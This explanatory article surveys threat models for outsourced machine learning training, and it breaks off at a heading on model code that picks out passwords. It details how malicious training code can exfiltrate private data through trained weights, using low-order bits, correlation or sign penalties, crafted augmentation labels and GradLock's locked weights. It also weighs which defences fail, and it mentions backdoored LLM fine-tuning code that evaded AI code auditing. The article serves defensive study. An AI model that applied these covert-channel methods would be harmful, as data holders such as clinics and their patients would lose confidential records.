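# Trusting third-party training code and released models: threat models for machine learning services and algorithm marketplaces

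## The parties, what each wants to protect, and what a threat model states

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program's settings to fit a set of examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. Organisations that own good examples, such as hospitals with scans and banks with loan records, often lack people who can design training algorithms and the processors that a large model needs. So they run code that outsiders wrote, rent training as a service, or download a model that somebody else has trained.

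Each of these arrangements exposes something valuable to a stranger. It may be the customer's records, the seller's algorithm, the finished model, or just the customer's money if the service differs from its description. Security researchers describe this exposure with a *threat model*, a statement of who the adversary is, what the adversary controls, sees and wants, and which other parties they assume are honest.

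### How a clinic would train a classifier

Suppose a clinic wants software that takes a chest scan and answers "suspicious" or "clear". It has thousands of old scans, each with a radiologist's verdict. The model is a mathematical function that maps scans to answers using many adjustable numbers, called *weights* (or parameters). The image classifiers in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) have 460,000 to 880,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

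Training is a search for weights that give the right answers. A *loss function* turns each wrong answer into a number, larger for worse mistakes, and the training code tries to make the average small. In the notation of Song and colleagues the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \Omega(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for a scan, yᵢ for the radiologist's verdict on it, and f_θ(xᵢ) for the model's answer. The usual method takes a small batch of scans, calculates which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, moves it slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

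The extra term Ω(θ) is *regularisation*. A model with enough weights can memorise its training scans and then do badly on new patients, which engineers call overfitting. A penalty on the weights discourages this. One common choice is λ Σ θᵢ², which penalises large weights more heavily, and λ sets the penalty's strength. *Data augmentation* also discourages overfitting. The code makes additional training examples from existing ones, for instance by mirroring a scan or adding noise to it. Both steps are so common that a clinic without a specialist would have no reason to examine them closely in somebody else's code.

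The clinic keeps some scans out of training. *Held-out testing* means measuring the model's accuracy on those scans and comparing it with accuracy on the training scans. If accuracy on the held-out scans is high and the gap is small, the clinic accepts the model. This is a good test of whether the model does its job, but it doesn't show what other information the weights might carry. Song and colleagues suspect that a data holder with good scores may never ask "what *else* did the model capture about my training data?"

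A clinic can also start from a model that already performs a similar task. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model's existing weights on a new, usually smaller dataset, and it costs far less than training from scratch.

Someone with *white-box access* to a model can read its weights, while someone with *black-box access* can only submit scans and see the answers. A black-box interface may return only a label, a few scores, or a score for every possible answer, each giving an attacker more information than the one before.

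### Four ways to get the same classifier

The clinic can get its classifier in at least four ways, which differ in who writes the code, who runs it and who ends up with the weights.

| Arrangement | Who wrote the training code | Who runs the training | Who holds the weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party code run at home | The authors of a software library | The clinic | The clinic |
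| Algorithm from a marketplace | The seller | The platform operator | The clinic, perhaps in a file that only the seller's code can open |
| Training rented as a service | The service provider | The service provider | Usually the service provider |
| Downloaded model, fine-tuned locally | The authors of a library, or the clinic | The clinic | The clinic, though the publisher has the starting weights |

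In all four cases, the clinic is the *data holder*, and when it pays, it is also the *buyer*. The *end user* is whoever relies on the answers, here a radiologist or ultimately a patient.

When training runs in-house, the only outsider is the *code provider*, who wrote the training code. No one else has access to the scans, as long as the code does what its documentation describes. That condition may not hold. Song and colleagues point out that non-experts may not audit even open code, and that an intruder can alter a library by breaking into the repository that distributes it.

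The marketplace adds a *platform operator*, the company whose computers run the seller's code on the clinic's data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, operates such a marketplace. According to AWS's *Security and intellectual property with Amazon SageMaker AI*, the seller's code runs in the buyer's account without network access, the seller cannot access the buyer's data, and the buyer cannot open the seller's code. The document also advises sellers to encrypt trained model files that might reveal trade secrets, and to put the keys inside the sealed code. If the seller follows that advice, the clinic cannot read the model trained on its own patients' scans, even though the model is in the clinic's own storage.

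In rented training, one company is both the code provider and the platform operator. The clinic uploads its scans, pays, and gets access to a model. Treating the two roles as separate would give no protection here, because the same people hold both.

In the last arrangement, the outsider is a *model publisher*, who trained a general model and put it on a hub such as Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models. The publisher never receives the scans, but the clinic starts training its classifier from the publisher's weights, including anything the publisher put into them.

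Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021), in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments*, list three assets that these parties want to protect: the data, the model, and the training program, which contains trade secrets such as how a company prepares its data. The clinic cannot know that the program handles the scans properly without inspecting it, but an inspection would reveal the seller's secrets. Special processors can prove to the clinic which program is running, but as Duy and colleagues note, this does not prove that the program behaves well. A fourth asset is the service itself. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, call this service integrity, which roughly means that the customer gets the model promised in the contract and is billed as agreed.

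How finely to divide the parties is a matter of judgement. Duy and colleagues use three: the data owner, the owner of the model and program, and the platform provider. This division fits a company that sells answers from its own model, but it fits the marketplace less well, because there the seller owns the program and the clinic keeps the model. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who cooperate, distinguishes eight roles, including code provider, model provider, model trainer and model owner. The longer list is clumsier, but it lets an analyst treat the seller as dishonest while trusting the company that runs the seller's code.

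### What became of the early services

Companies have sold model training to non-specialists since at least 2012. Google (2012) advertised its Prediction API as a way for developers to train their own models with Google's algorithms, for tasks such as spotting spam or routing messages. In 2017, Song and colleagues listed Amazon ML, Microsoft's Azure ML and several start-ups alongside it. They also described Algorithmia, a marketplace where developers uploaded programs, including training programs, and customers paid to run them on their own data. Algorithmia could cut a program off from the internet, and it warned customers with sensitive data to use only programs restricted this way.

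Hardly any of these services survive under their old names. Google shut down the Prediction API on 30 April 2018 and sent its users to Cloud Machine Learning Engine. That product became AI Platform, according to Apache Airflow's *Google Cloud AI Platform Operators*, and its functions have since moved to Google's Vertex AI. Google Cloud deprecated AI Platform's prediction service in July 2023 and set its shutdown for 31 January 2025. Amazon ML no longer accepts new users, and AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* directs them to SageMaker AI. Microsoft's service started in May 2015, and from December 2021 customers could no longer create anything new on it. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Studio (classic)* gives its retirement date as 31 August 2024.

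Algorithmia switched from its original business to software that helps companies run their own models, Global Venturing reported. DataRobot, a company in the same field, bought it in July 2021. Algorithmia had more than 130,000 users by then, according to GeekWire.

Algorithmia, the company that made the marketplace arrangement known, is gone, but the arrangement continues on AWS. AWS lists two kinds of machine learning product for sale: model packages, which are already trained, and algorithms, which the buyer trains on its own data. The steps for using an algorithm are close to those of 2017. The buyer subscribes and starts a training job, and AWS saves the resulting model in the buyer's storage. Threat models that researchers wrote for Algorithmia therefore still describe a kind of product that a clinic can buy.

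Rented training has changed more, because many customers now skip it and send text to a large general model that the provider has already trained. Zhou and colleagues see three consequences for security: instructions and data travel through the same channel, in ordinary language; users can turn the model against the company that runs it; and many customers share one running system, so one customer's requests can affect how quickly another gets responses. New parties have also appeared, such as resellers who pass requests to a provider the customer never deals with.

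Paid fine-tuning, where the customer uploads examples and the provider adjusts a copy of its model, falls between the old service and the new. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version in steps, according to its *Deprecations*. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to start new jobs on 2 July, and the remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base model. A clinic that had fine-tuned a model it downloaded would not face that deadline.

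### The questions a threat model answers

For any of these arrangements, the analyst has to ask who attacks, what the attacker controls, what the attacker sees and when, what the attacker wants, and who else is honest. Duddu and colleagues give a more formal checklist with seven entries: the attacker's role, aim, willingness to break the rules or only observe, number of queries to the model, ability to adapt later queries to earlier answers, knowledge of the model, and knowledge of the training data. The checklist is useful, but all seven entries describe the attacker, so the analyst still has to record separately who is trustworthy.

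Song and colleagues state their threat model explicitly. The attacker is the code provider, who controls parts of the training code, such as the augmentation or the regularisation term, or can alter the weights after training. The attacker sees nothing during training, neither the scans nor the progress of the run. Afterwards the attacker sees either the weights or only the labels that the model returns, and wants to recover as much of the training data as possible. The platform is honest. It keeps the code from communicating with anyone and erases its working memory at the end. Under these assumptions the data can leave only inside the model, which must first pass the clinic's tests.

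Changing one of these answers can change the threat. If the code has a network connection, it can simply send the scans to the attacker. A clinic that runs a downloaded library on an ordinary office computer is in this position. If the platform operator is dishonest, sealing the seller's code does little to protect the scans, because the operator can read them directly unless the hardware prevents it.

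A threat model also states what access the code provider has to the trained model after the sale, which is the easiest part to overlook. If the clinic keeps its classifier private, the code provider in this threat model gets nothing, however malicious the code was. If the clinic publishes the weights so that other hospitals can use them, the code provider can download them too. If the clinic puts the classifier into an app for referring doctors, the code provider can open an account. Song and colleagues had this last case in mind when they assumed the most limited form of black-box access, in which each query returns only a label. The clinic's records would show a supplier it once paid and a new user with normal permissions, with nothing to connect the two.

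Different branches of research also assume different adversaries, often without saying so. Zhou and colleagues observe that work on encrypted computation assumes a provider who is curious about the customer's data, work on getting models to break their rules assumes an honest provider and a malicious user, and work on stealing models treats the provider as the victim. A clinic reading about a defence against "the adversary" should find out which of these people the researchers meant, because a defence against customers who steal models won't stop a provider from reading the clinic's scans.

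### Attackers who combine roles

The code provider who returns as a customer is one person in two roles, but two separate attackers can also divide the work. Duddu and colleagues use the word *collusion* only for explicit coordination in which the result of one attack improves another. This can be as simple as one attacker selling results to another. Someone looking for an input that fools a model may send it thousands of queries and discard most of the answers, while a second attacker who wants to copy the model would gladly buy them.

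Their survey found 28 papers in which an attack during training helped a later attack on the finished model, and 12 in which both attacks came after training. They then tested some combinations that nobody had tried. In one, the second attacker wanted to learn whether people with a given attribute made up 45% or 55% of the training data. For a clinic, the equivalent might be the share of its patients from one ethnic group. The attacker trains many imitation models, some on each kind of data, and learns to tell the two groups apart. With imitations built independently of the target, the attack was right 70% of the time on a set of celebrity photographs, where guessing gives 50%, and the result varied widely from run to run. Accuracy rose to between 98% and 99% when a colluding attacker first copied the target by querying it and those copies served as the imitations. On a second set of faces,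 accuracy rose from 55% to above 90%.

Collusion does not always help attackers. Duddu and colleagues also tested whether poisoning the training data with bad examples would make a model easier to copy later, and found that it made copying harder. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, the copy made with the largest budget matched a clean model's predictions on about 67% of test pictures and a poisoned model's on about 40%. This evidence is limited because even the lightest poisoning cut the target's own accuracy from 62% to 34%, which any owner would notice in a held-out test. The experiment does not show what a subtler attack would do.

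How much an attacker gains from a partner also depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who can read the weights does not need a partner to copy the model through queries, and Duddu and colleagues mark collusion as unnecessary in that case. For the clinic, cooperation between outsiders is therefore mainly a worry while the model stays behind an interface, since each attacker can work alone once the weights are public.

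## A malicious training algorithm inside a sealed marketplace

Suppose the clinic takes Algorithmia's advice and runs a seller's training program without an internet connection, on an honest platform. Song and colleagues built four working methods that still let the seller get the scans through the trained classifier.

### How tight the seal can be

Cutting the network connection is the simplest form of isolation. *CQSTR* (Zhai, Yin and colleagues, 2016), which Ristenpart also worked on, goes further. It runs the seller's program in a *cloud container*, a group of virtual machines with a written list of the connections, storage and software they may use. The platform blocks everything else. Once the first machine starts, even the seller who owns the container cannot change the list, and the customer can ask the platform to confirm what the list contains before handing over any data. The customer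 has to trust the cloud company, because *CQSTR*'s threat model excludes dishonest employees and break-ins at the company.

One of their test cases closely resembles the clinic's situation. PredictionIO, an open-source program for training prediction models, read private records in one container. A web server in a second container used the resulting model to answer queries from the public. The containers shared a storage area, and the training side could write at most 1 MB to it, the estimated size of the model.

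That limit is sensible, but 1 MB can still hold 400 uncompressed grey-scale photographs of 50 by 50 pixels, at 8 bits a pixel. Zhai and colleagues avoided the problem by using a prediction template that they trusted. They acknowledge that containment is enough only when the output goes back to the customer alone, and that a customer who lets it go elsewhere has to place some trust in the code.

### The model as a covert channel

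Lampson (1973) described an early form of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot leak the data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program could vary how heavily it loads the computer, and a second program could read the pattern. Lampson called this a *covert channel*, meaning a channel not intended for passing information. The program could also hide information in the bill, since the program's owner must get a copy.

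In Lampson's terms, a trained model is more like the bill, which he classed as a legitimate channel, than like the computer's load, which he classed as a covert one. The customer is buying the model, so it has to leave the sealed environment, and it has room for more than its official content. "Covert channel" is now commonly used more broadly, and *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, by Shmatikov and Song, applies the term to a model's unused capacity.

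A trained model differs from Lampson's bill mainly in how much it can hold. Lampson thought a bill in a fixed format could carry a few bits, or tens of bits, whereas even a small image classifier has room for millions. His complete remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into the channel. That doesn't work here, because a customer who could dictate the weights would have no reason to buy a training algorithm. Lampson also pointed out that a program that leaks usually leaves no evidence, unlike one that does its job badly and gives wrong answers.

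Models can also leak information about their training data by accident. In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has a record works out whether it was in the training data, for example whether the clinic trained its model on a certain patient's scan. Models also learn features unrelated to their task. Shmatikov and Song found that the lower layers of a classifier trained to tell men from women also separated faces by race.

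Song and colleagues compare this accidental leakage to a side channel, where an attacker listens to a system that gives off information unintentionally. A covert channel also has a sender. These attacks recover whole images and texts because the sender can choose which records to take and encode them in a form the receiver can read. Membership inference works best on models that do much better on their training data than on new data, a gap that a held-out test would expose. The malicious models of Song and colleagues do well on new data, so they lack this warning sign.

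### Hiding data in the weights

In their experiments, Song and colleagues used public data in place of private records. CIFAR10 has 50,000 small training pictures of objects in 10 classes. Labeled Faces in the Wild has 13,233 photographs of faces, used for classifying gender. FaceScrub has 76,541 photographs of 530 people, used both for classifying gender and for identifying the person. The two text datasets were 20 Newsgroups, with about 20,000 online postings in 20 categories, and IMDB, with 50,000 film reviews, each positive or negative. For each task, the researchers first trained an honest model, then compared the malicious models with it on held-out data.

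**Overwriting low-order bits.** Each weight in these models is a 32-bit number. The first 9 bits give its sign and rough size, and the other 23 give the fine detail, most of which the model doesn't need. The seller's code trains the model honestly. It then compresses some of the training data, encrypts it, and writes it over the last b bits of every weight. With ℓ weights there is room for ℓ × b bits. For the CIFAR10 classifier,

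$$460{,}000 \times 18 = 8{,}280{,}000,$$

or about 8.3 million hidden bits. Overwriting 18 bits changes a weight by about 3% at most, and accuracy fell only from 92.89% to 92.75%. The space would hold roughly 1,000 of the training pictures in grey-scale, without compression. Anyone with the weights and the key can read the bits back and get an exact copy.

Text classifiers have even more room for hidden data. The 20 Newsgroups model has a weight for each of 130,000 words in each of 20 categories, 2.6 million in all. Song and colleagues hid 22 bits in each weight, for a total of 57.2 million bits of compressed text, which amounted to 70% of the training corpus. They tested two common kinds of linear classifier. Accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points in one and fell by 0.11 in the other, a logistic regression.

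**Adding a correlation term.** The second method hides the data while training is still going on. The seller's code adds this term to the loss:

$$C = -\lambda_c\,|r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\theta, s)}{\sigma_\theta\,\sigma_s}$$

Here s is a list of secret numbers, one for each weight, such as the brightness of the pixels in the training pictures. The correlation coefficient r is the covariance of the weights and the secret numbers, which measures how much they rise and fall together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Its absolute value |r| runs from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for an exact one. Because of the minus sign, training can lower the loss by increasing |r|, and λ_c controls how much a given increase lowers it.

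To recover the pictures, the attacker rescales the weights so that the smallest becomes black and the largest white. Sometimes the result is a photographic negative, because the term rewards a negative correlation as much as a positive one. Each weight encodes one pixel, and the model for Labeled Faces in the Wild held 300 faces. The recovered pixels of those faces were off by an average of 16.6 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the model lost 0.08 points of accuracy. For CIFAR10, the average error was 29.9 and the model lost 1.80 points.

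Words have no brightness values to hide, so the code gives each word its own list of 20 pseudorandom numbers and hides those instead. In the best case, a classifier of film reviews, 98% of the recovered words were in the original review and 94% of the original words were recovered. Hiding the text lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.15 percentage points.

**Penalising the wrong signs.** The third method uses only whether each weight is positive or negative. The code turns the secret into a list of +1s and −1s and adds the penalty

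$$P(\theta,s) = \frac{\lambda_s}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\left|\max(0,-\theta_i s_i)\right|.$$

If a weight has the right sign, θᵢsᵢ is positive and the penalty for that weight is zero. If the sign is wrong, the penalty grows with the size of the weight, so training pushes the weight towards and then past zero. The attacker later reads a positive weight as 1 and a negative one as 0.

Each pixel now takes eight weights instead of one, so the CIFAR10 model held 56 pictures, compared with 455 with the correlation term. The copies were much better, though, with an average error of 3.52, and the model's accuracy fell by 0.58 points. Text came out badly because it takes 17 signs to identify a word, and a single wrong sign gives a completely different word. Depending on the model and the setting, between 56% and 76% of the recovered words were in the original. Song and colleagues expected error-correcting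 codes to improve on this but didn't try them.

Both terms go where an ordinary regularisation term would. If every weight had the wrong sign, the penalty would be the same as a standard one that engineers use to keep weights small.

### Getting whole faces out of one-bit answers

If the clinic keeps the weights private and lets outsiders only submit scans, the first three methods give the seller nothing. The fourth method needs only this black-box access, even when the model returns just a label. It changes the data augmentation step and leaves the training algorithm unchanged.

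The seller's code generates artificial pictures from a secret recipe and adds them to the training set. Whatever the pictures show, their labels encode the information the seller wants to steal, with "suspicious" standing for 1, say, and "clear" for 0. The model has enough capacity to learn both the real scans and these arbitrary labels. Once the classifier is in use, the seller regenerates the pictures from the recipe, submits them, and records the model's answers.

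In the FaceScrub experiment, each face has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pixels. Song and colleagues reduced each pixel to one of 16 shades of grey, which takes 4 bits, so one face takes 10,000 bits. A classifier that answers only "male" or "female" leaks one bit per answer, so hiding a face takes 10,000 artificial pictures during training, and recovering it takes 10,000 queries. Adding 170,000 artificial pictures, enough to encode 17 faces, meant training on three artificial pictures for every real one, but accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

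The attack recovered only 17 of 57,000 faces, but Song and colleagues argue that in medical image analysis even one recovered training record is a serious breach. The attacker may not need images either. If the scan files include patients' names, extracting a 50-character name and diagnosis would take only 400 answers from the model, at 8 bits per character and one bit per answer.

Models with more possible answers leak faster. Song and colleagues got 4 bits from each answer of a model that sorted newsgroup postings into 20 categories. They added 11,000 artificial documents to the training data, about as many as there were real ones, and recovered the first 100 words of 26 postings without error from one type of classifier, whose accuracy fell by 0.07 points. This result assumes that the attacker knew the exact vocabulary of the training texts. With a word list from public sources, 94% of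 the recovered words were still right, but accuracy fell by 1.27 points.

The table compares the four methods on the FaceScrub gender classifier, which scores 97.44% when trained honestly.

| Method | What the seller's code changes | Access the seller needs | What the model carried | Average pixel error (0–255) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits, 20 per weight | The weights, after training | White-box | 9.2 million bits, enough for 460 uncompressed faces | 0 | −0.11 |
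| Correlation term | The loss | White-box | About 200 faces | 15.0 | −0.16 |
| Sign penalty | The loss | White-box | About 25 faces | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Artificial inputs | The augmentation | Black-box | 17 faces | 11.4 | −0.50 |

### Where the accuracy test might have caught it

Accuracy fell by more than 2 points in four of the experiments. Three involved identifying people in FaceScrub, where the model has to choose among 530 names and has less spare capacity. The sign penalty lowered accuracy there by 2.63 points. Accuracy fell by 2.62 points when Song and colleagues added 55,000 artificial inputs, and by 3.72 points when they added 110,000. In the fourth experiment, a newsgroup classifier lost 2.47 points with 22,000 artificial documents made from the public word list.

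A cautious attacker could use a weaker sign penalty, which reduced accuracy on the face recognition task by only 0.09 points but raised the average pixel error from about 7 to about 40. An attacker who can see the weights can do better by overwriting their low-order bits, which reduced accuracy on the same task by 0.13 points and produced exact copies of the images.

The clinic would probably also fail to notice a 3.72-point drop in accuracy. Song and colleagues could measure it because they had trained an honest model on the same data. The clinic would see only a classifier that is right 86.4% of the time and decide whether that was good enough. It could buy a second algorithm from an unrelated seller and compare the two, but two honest algorithms may well differ by that much.

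### Which defences hold

Network isolation is necessary, but it does not control what the model contains. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point to the same gap in today's trusted research environments and data clean rooms, where analysts work on confidential records inside a closed system and auditors check what leaves. These audits, they write, typically look for files of data and do not examine what a set of weights might encode. Older leaks are also hard to close completely. More than forty years after Lampson described billing as a possible leak, Zhai and colleagues still listed itemised billing among the channels they could not fully block.

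Song and colleagues' strongest recommendation is that data holders demand the code and understand what it does. They admit that a reader may miss the attack because it looks so much like normal practice, and some evidence supports this. In a user study by Kim and colleagues, 93.3% of participants failed to spot malicious logic in a training tool. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports that malicious training code got past both static analysis, which checks a program without running it, and AI code auditing.

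A reviewer who knows these methods could check the training code for two signs of them. A malicious penalty on the weights depends on the training records, whereas an ordinary one depends only on the weights. Malicious augmentation computes labels from other data instead of copying the label of the original scan. But buyers on AWS's marketplace don't get access to the code, so they can't make these checks.

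Low-order bits are the easiest channel to close. The clinic can overwrite them with random noise, which destroys anything hidden there and, according to Song and colleagues, doesn't affect the model's performance. Storing the weights in a shorter format also works. Kim and colleagues found that quantisation (rounding weights to fewer bits) and pruning (deleting unimportant weights) both erased data hidden in low-order bits, though they designed their own attack to survive both.

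The noise has little effect on the other three methods because it preserves the weights' signs, the large-scale pattern that carries the correlation, and the model's answers to the artificial pictures. The clinic also can't add noise unless it can open the model file. If the seller has encrypted the file as a trade secret, only the seller's code can alter the weights.

Inspecting the distribution of a model's weights catches some attacks. In a model trained honestly, the weights of a layer form a bell-shaped curve around zero. Song and colleagues found that the correlation term produced a very different shape. The sign penalty crowded the weights closer to zero, but a common legitimate penalty has a similar effect, so this would be weak evidence against a seller. Artificial inputs left no visible trace in the distribution. The clinic would also need to know what distribution to expect for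 that kind of model, and a customer without specialists probably wouldn't.

A smaller model has less capacity to store hidden data. Song and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 11,000 artificial inputs each. The small networks performed their official task about as well as the large ones but were much worse at reproducing the hidden data. Limiting model size is therefore a defence that sacrifices little performance, if the clinic can insist on it. In a marketplace the seller normally chooses the size, so the buyer or the platform would have to impose a limit. Zhai and colleagues' cap on output could provide that limit if the operator based it on what the task needs, not on the size of the model the seller delivers.

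The most reliable defence is to keep the model away from the seller altogether. In *Chiron*, a design for rented training that two of the same authors worked on, Hunt, Song and colleagues (2018) let only the customer whose data trained the model query it, because they knew of no general way to stop a maliciously designed model from leaking to whoever can query it. Under this defence, the clinic could not publish the classifier or offer it to referring doctors.

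Limiting queries is a compromise. At 100 queries a day, one account would need 100 days to recover a single FaceScrub face. An attacker with many accounts would be faster, and recovering smaller secrets takes far fewer queries. *Robust Membership Encoding* (2019), for instance, describes a way to plant one bit per record, from which the attacker can learn whether that record was in the training data.

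A clinic that does want to share its classifier therefore still has to trust the seller, or whoever reviewed the seller's code, even if the platform is honest.

### Least privilege for training

Song and colleagues ended by proposing that a model should capture only as much about its training data as its task requires. This extends the computer security principle of *least privilege*, under which each program gets only the access it needs for its job. They left open how to define this requirement exactly, how to train a model to meet it, and how to certify the result. Shmatikov and Song later repeated the proposal and added that nobody had a way to measure what a model has learned from its data.

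Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the trained model, is a partial defense. But in a marketplace, someone other than the seller would have to enforce it.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave the first formal definition of least privilege for machine learning. In their setting a user doesn't send a service the original photograph but a processed version Z, from which the service can work out an agreed fact Y, such as whether the person is smiling. Let S be any other fact about the photograph. Write q₁ for the best possible chance of guessing S correctly from the agreed fact alone, and q₂ for the best chance with the processed version as well. The processed version satisfies least privilege with limit γ if, for every such S,

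$$q_2 \le 2^{\gamma}\, q_1.$$

If γ is zero, the processed version gives away nothing beyond the agreed fact.

Stadler and colleagues then proved that this is very hard to achieve. Whenever the photograph leaves some uncertainty about the right label, usefulness measured on the same scale cannot exceed γ. If the processed version raises the service's accuracy at detecting smiles from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, the service can also guess some other fact roughly 1.8 times as well as before. In experiments on photographs of faces, they trained models to hide whichever attribute leaked most, and another attribute leaked instead.

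This is an advance in precision, but it addresses a different problem from the one Song and colleagues raised. It concerns what a processed record reveals to the service that receives it. In the marketplace, the seller receives a trained model, whose weights may hold information about thousands of records. The proof therefore doesn't show that least privilege in training is impossible, and a clinic can't use the definition to determine how much its classifier needed to store.

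*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege differently again, as the part of a trained language model's internal computation that a given request can reach. The operator can reduce this privilege for one user and restore it for another. The full weights stay in place, so someone who obtains them gets everything that training stored.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) considers training inside protected hardware, where only the trained model reveals anything about the data. It lists as an unsolved research question what such hardware could attest to that would give meaningful privacy assurance to a person whose record is used in training.

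## Training code that steals from a data holder who works offline

A clinic that does not want to rely on a marketplace can train its classifier on its own offline computers. No platform operator can then read the scans, and nobody outside the building can receive them while training runs. The scans may still leak through the model, because the clinic runs code that a stranger wrote and may later publish the model, give it to a partner or let outsiders query it.

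Two experiments from 2026 show how a malicious code provider can steal data from a holder who works offline. The first put the malicious code in a training toolkit and required the attacker to have access to the finished weights. In the second, the malicious code was part of the code that defines a language model, and the attacker needed only the model's answers.

### Pictures in weights that never change

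In July 2026, Kim and colleagues published an attack called GradLock. The attacker offers a free training toolkit on a site such as GitHub, and the clinic uses it because it is convenient. The attacker then does nothing until the trained model becomes available.

Training normally starts by setting the weights to small random numbers. GradLock does this too, except in part of the classifier's final layers, where it writes training pictures instead. Each pixel value is divided by 100 so that it doesn't disrupt training, then stored as one weight. The attacker knows the formula that picks the locations, so the model file needs no marker to show where the pictures are.

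Ordinary training would soon overwrite them. At each step the code calculates a *gradient*, a list of numbers giving the direction and strength with which to move each weight. GradLock changes this list before the update:

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} \leftarrow \nabla_W \mathcal{L} \odot (1 - M)$$

Here ∇_W 𝓛 is the gradient for the layer's weights W, M is 1 wherever a pixel is stored and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The weights that store pixels get a gradient of zero, so training doesn't change them. They still affect the model's answers, and the remaining weights adjust to compensate. To recover the pictures, the attacker reads the weights at the known locations and undoes the scaling.

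Kim and colleagues hid 100 pictures at a time, each 64 by 64 pixels, in five kinds of image classifier. The pictures came from MNIST (handwritten digits), Imagenette (photographs of objects) and CelebA (faces of celebrities). The recovered pictures scored 1.000 on SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, for every combination of classifier and dataset. The default setting has room for 146 pictures and lowered accuracy by about 0.2%. Hiding 246 pictures, the most they tried successfully, lowered it by about 0.9%.

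These small losses in accuracy depend on the shape of the model. The toolkit gives the classifier wide final layers with many spare weights. When Kim and colleagues made those layers narrow and stacked several of them, accuracy fell by more than 7% in the worst cases. A clinic that chose its own compact design would therefore be harder to attack.

### Why rounding does not erase the pictures

Quantisation destroys data hidden in low-order bits because it rounds those bits away, and if the data is compressed and encrypted, a few wrong bits can spoil much more than a few pixels. GradLock uses the whole value of a weight to store a pixel, so a small rounding error makes the pixel only slightly too light or too dark. Pruning blanks some pixels and fine-tuning adds noise to all of them, but the picture gets worse gradually.

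The recovery is near-exact only if nobody has altered the model since training. The pictures lost detail after 8-bit quantisation. They lost some colour after 30% of the weights were pruned and were visibly noisy after 20 further rounds of fine-tuning, though Kim and colleagues judged the faces still recognisable. Their paper shows sample pictures for these tests but gives no similarity scores. The fine-tuning used a very small step size, so more aggressive fine-tuning might do more damage.

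A separate group at Inria, the French computer science institute, provides stronger evidence. In *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026) compressed each slice of a medical scan into 512 numbers that resemble ordinary starting weights. They replaced a model's real starting weights with these numbers, then trained it normally without locking any weights. A 30 MB model that outlines brain tumours could carry up to 99 MRI volumes this way. With about a tenth of the weights in use, the recovered slices scored 0.83 for similarity, falling to 0.68 after fine-tuning designed to destroy hidden data. The tumour outlines got somewhat worse, from 77.0 to 73.9 on a 100-point overlap score. Locking the weights raised the similarity after fine-tuning to 0.72 but cut the overlap score to 68.7, a large loss of accuracy that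 locking did not cause in GradLock.

The attacker in that paper is a researcher who trains a model inside a secure facility and exports it. A code provider could also use the method if the toolkit included the compression network.

The same team invented the fine-tuning treatment. In *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025) recommended it to facilities that let researchers export models. The treatment changes a model's early layers a lot and its later layers little, and it ruined the pictures that two older attacks had hidden. The team warned that an attacker might start training from weights that already contained the data. A year later they built a version of that attack, and it withstood the treatment.

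Both Kim and colleagues and the 2026 Inria paper suggest reordering the weights instead. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't affect the model's answers, as long as their connections to the next layer are reordered to match. The attacker would then look for pixels in the wrong locations. Neither tested this. In GradLock, each picture lies along one row of a layer's weight table, so swapping whole rows would move the pictures but leave them intact. The clinic would have to reorder the weights within the rows.

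Kim and colleagues compared the weights of ten honest and ten tampered models for each dataset and concluded that the statistical differences were small. That is fair for MNIST and CelebA, but on Imagenette tampering halved the standard deviation of the weights, from 0.214 to 0.106. Someone with honest models for comparison could well notice this, though the clinic would seldom have any. A simpler check would be to save a copy of the weights early in training and look for ones that are the same at the end, since GradLock locks 49% of the layer's weights at its default setting. Kim and colleagues do not report trying this.

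### The thirty students

Kim and colleagues also tested whether users would notice the malicious code. They gave 30 final-year software students code for a course project, which was to train a program that recognises a particular person's face. The malicious part was in a helper file, inside a function that appeared to set the starting weights. The students knew Python and had taken a basic AI course, but they were not security specialists, and their grades depended mainly on how well the model performed.

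The paper gives its headline figure, 93.3%, as the share of students who missed the malicious logic, the share who ran the code without changing or examining it, and the share who handed in the tampered model. These cannot all be right, because five of the 30 students (16.7%) tried to inspect the code and only one (3.3%) found the problem, which means 29 (96.7%) missed it.

Either way, almost no students noticed GradLock. The one who found it had used an AI code review tool. The sample was small, there was no comparison group of experienced engineers, and a student given code by a course has more reason to trust it than a hospital that found the same code online. The study provides some evidence about people who don't inspect the code, but since only five students did, it provides very little about how hard GradLock is to find.

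### Model code that picks out passwords

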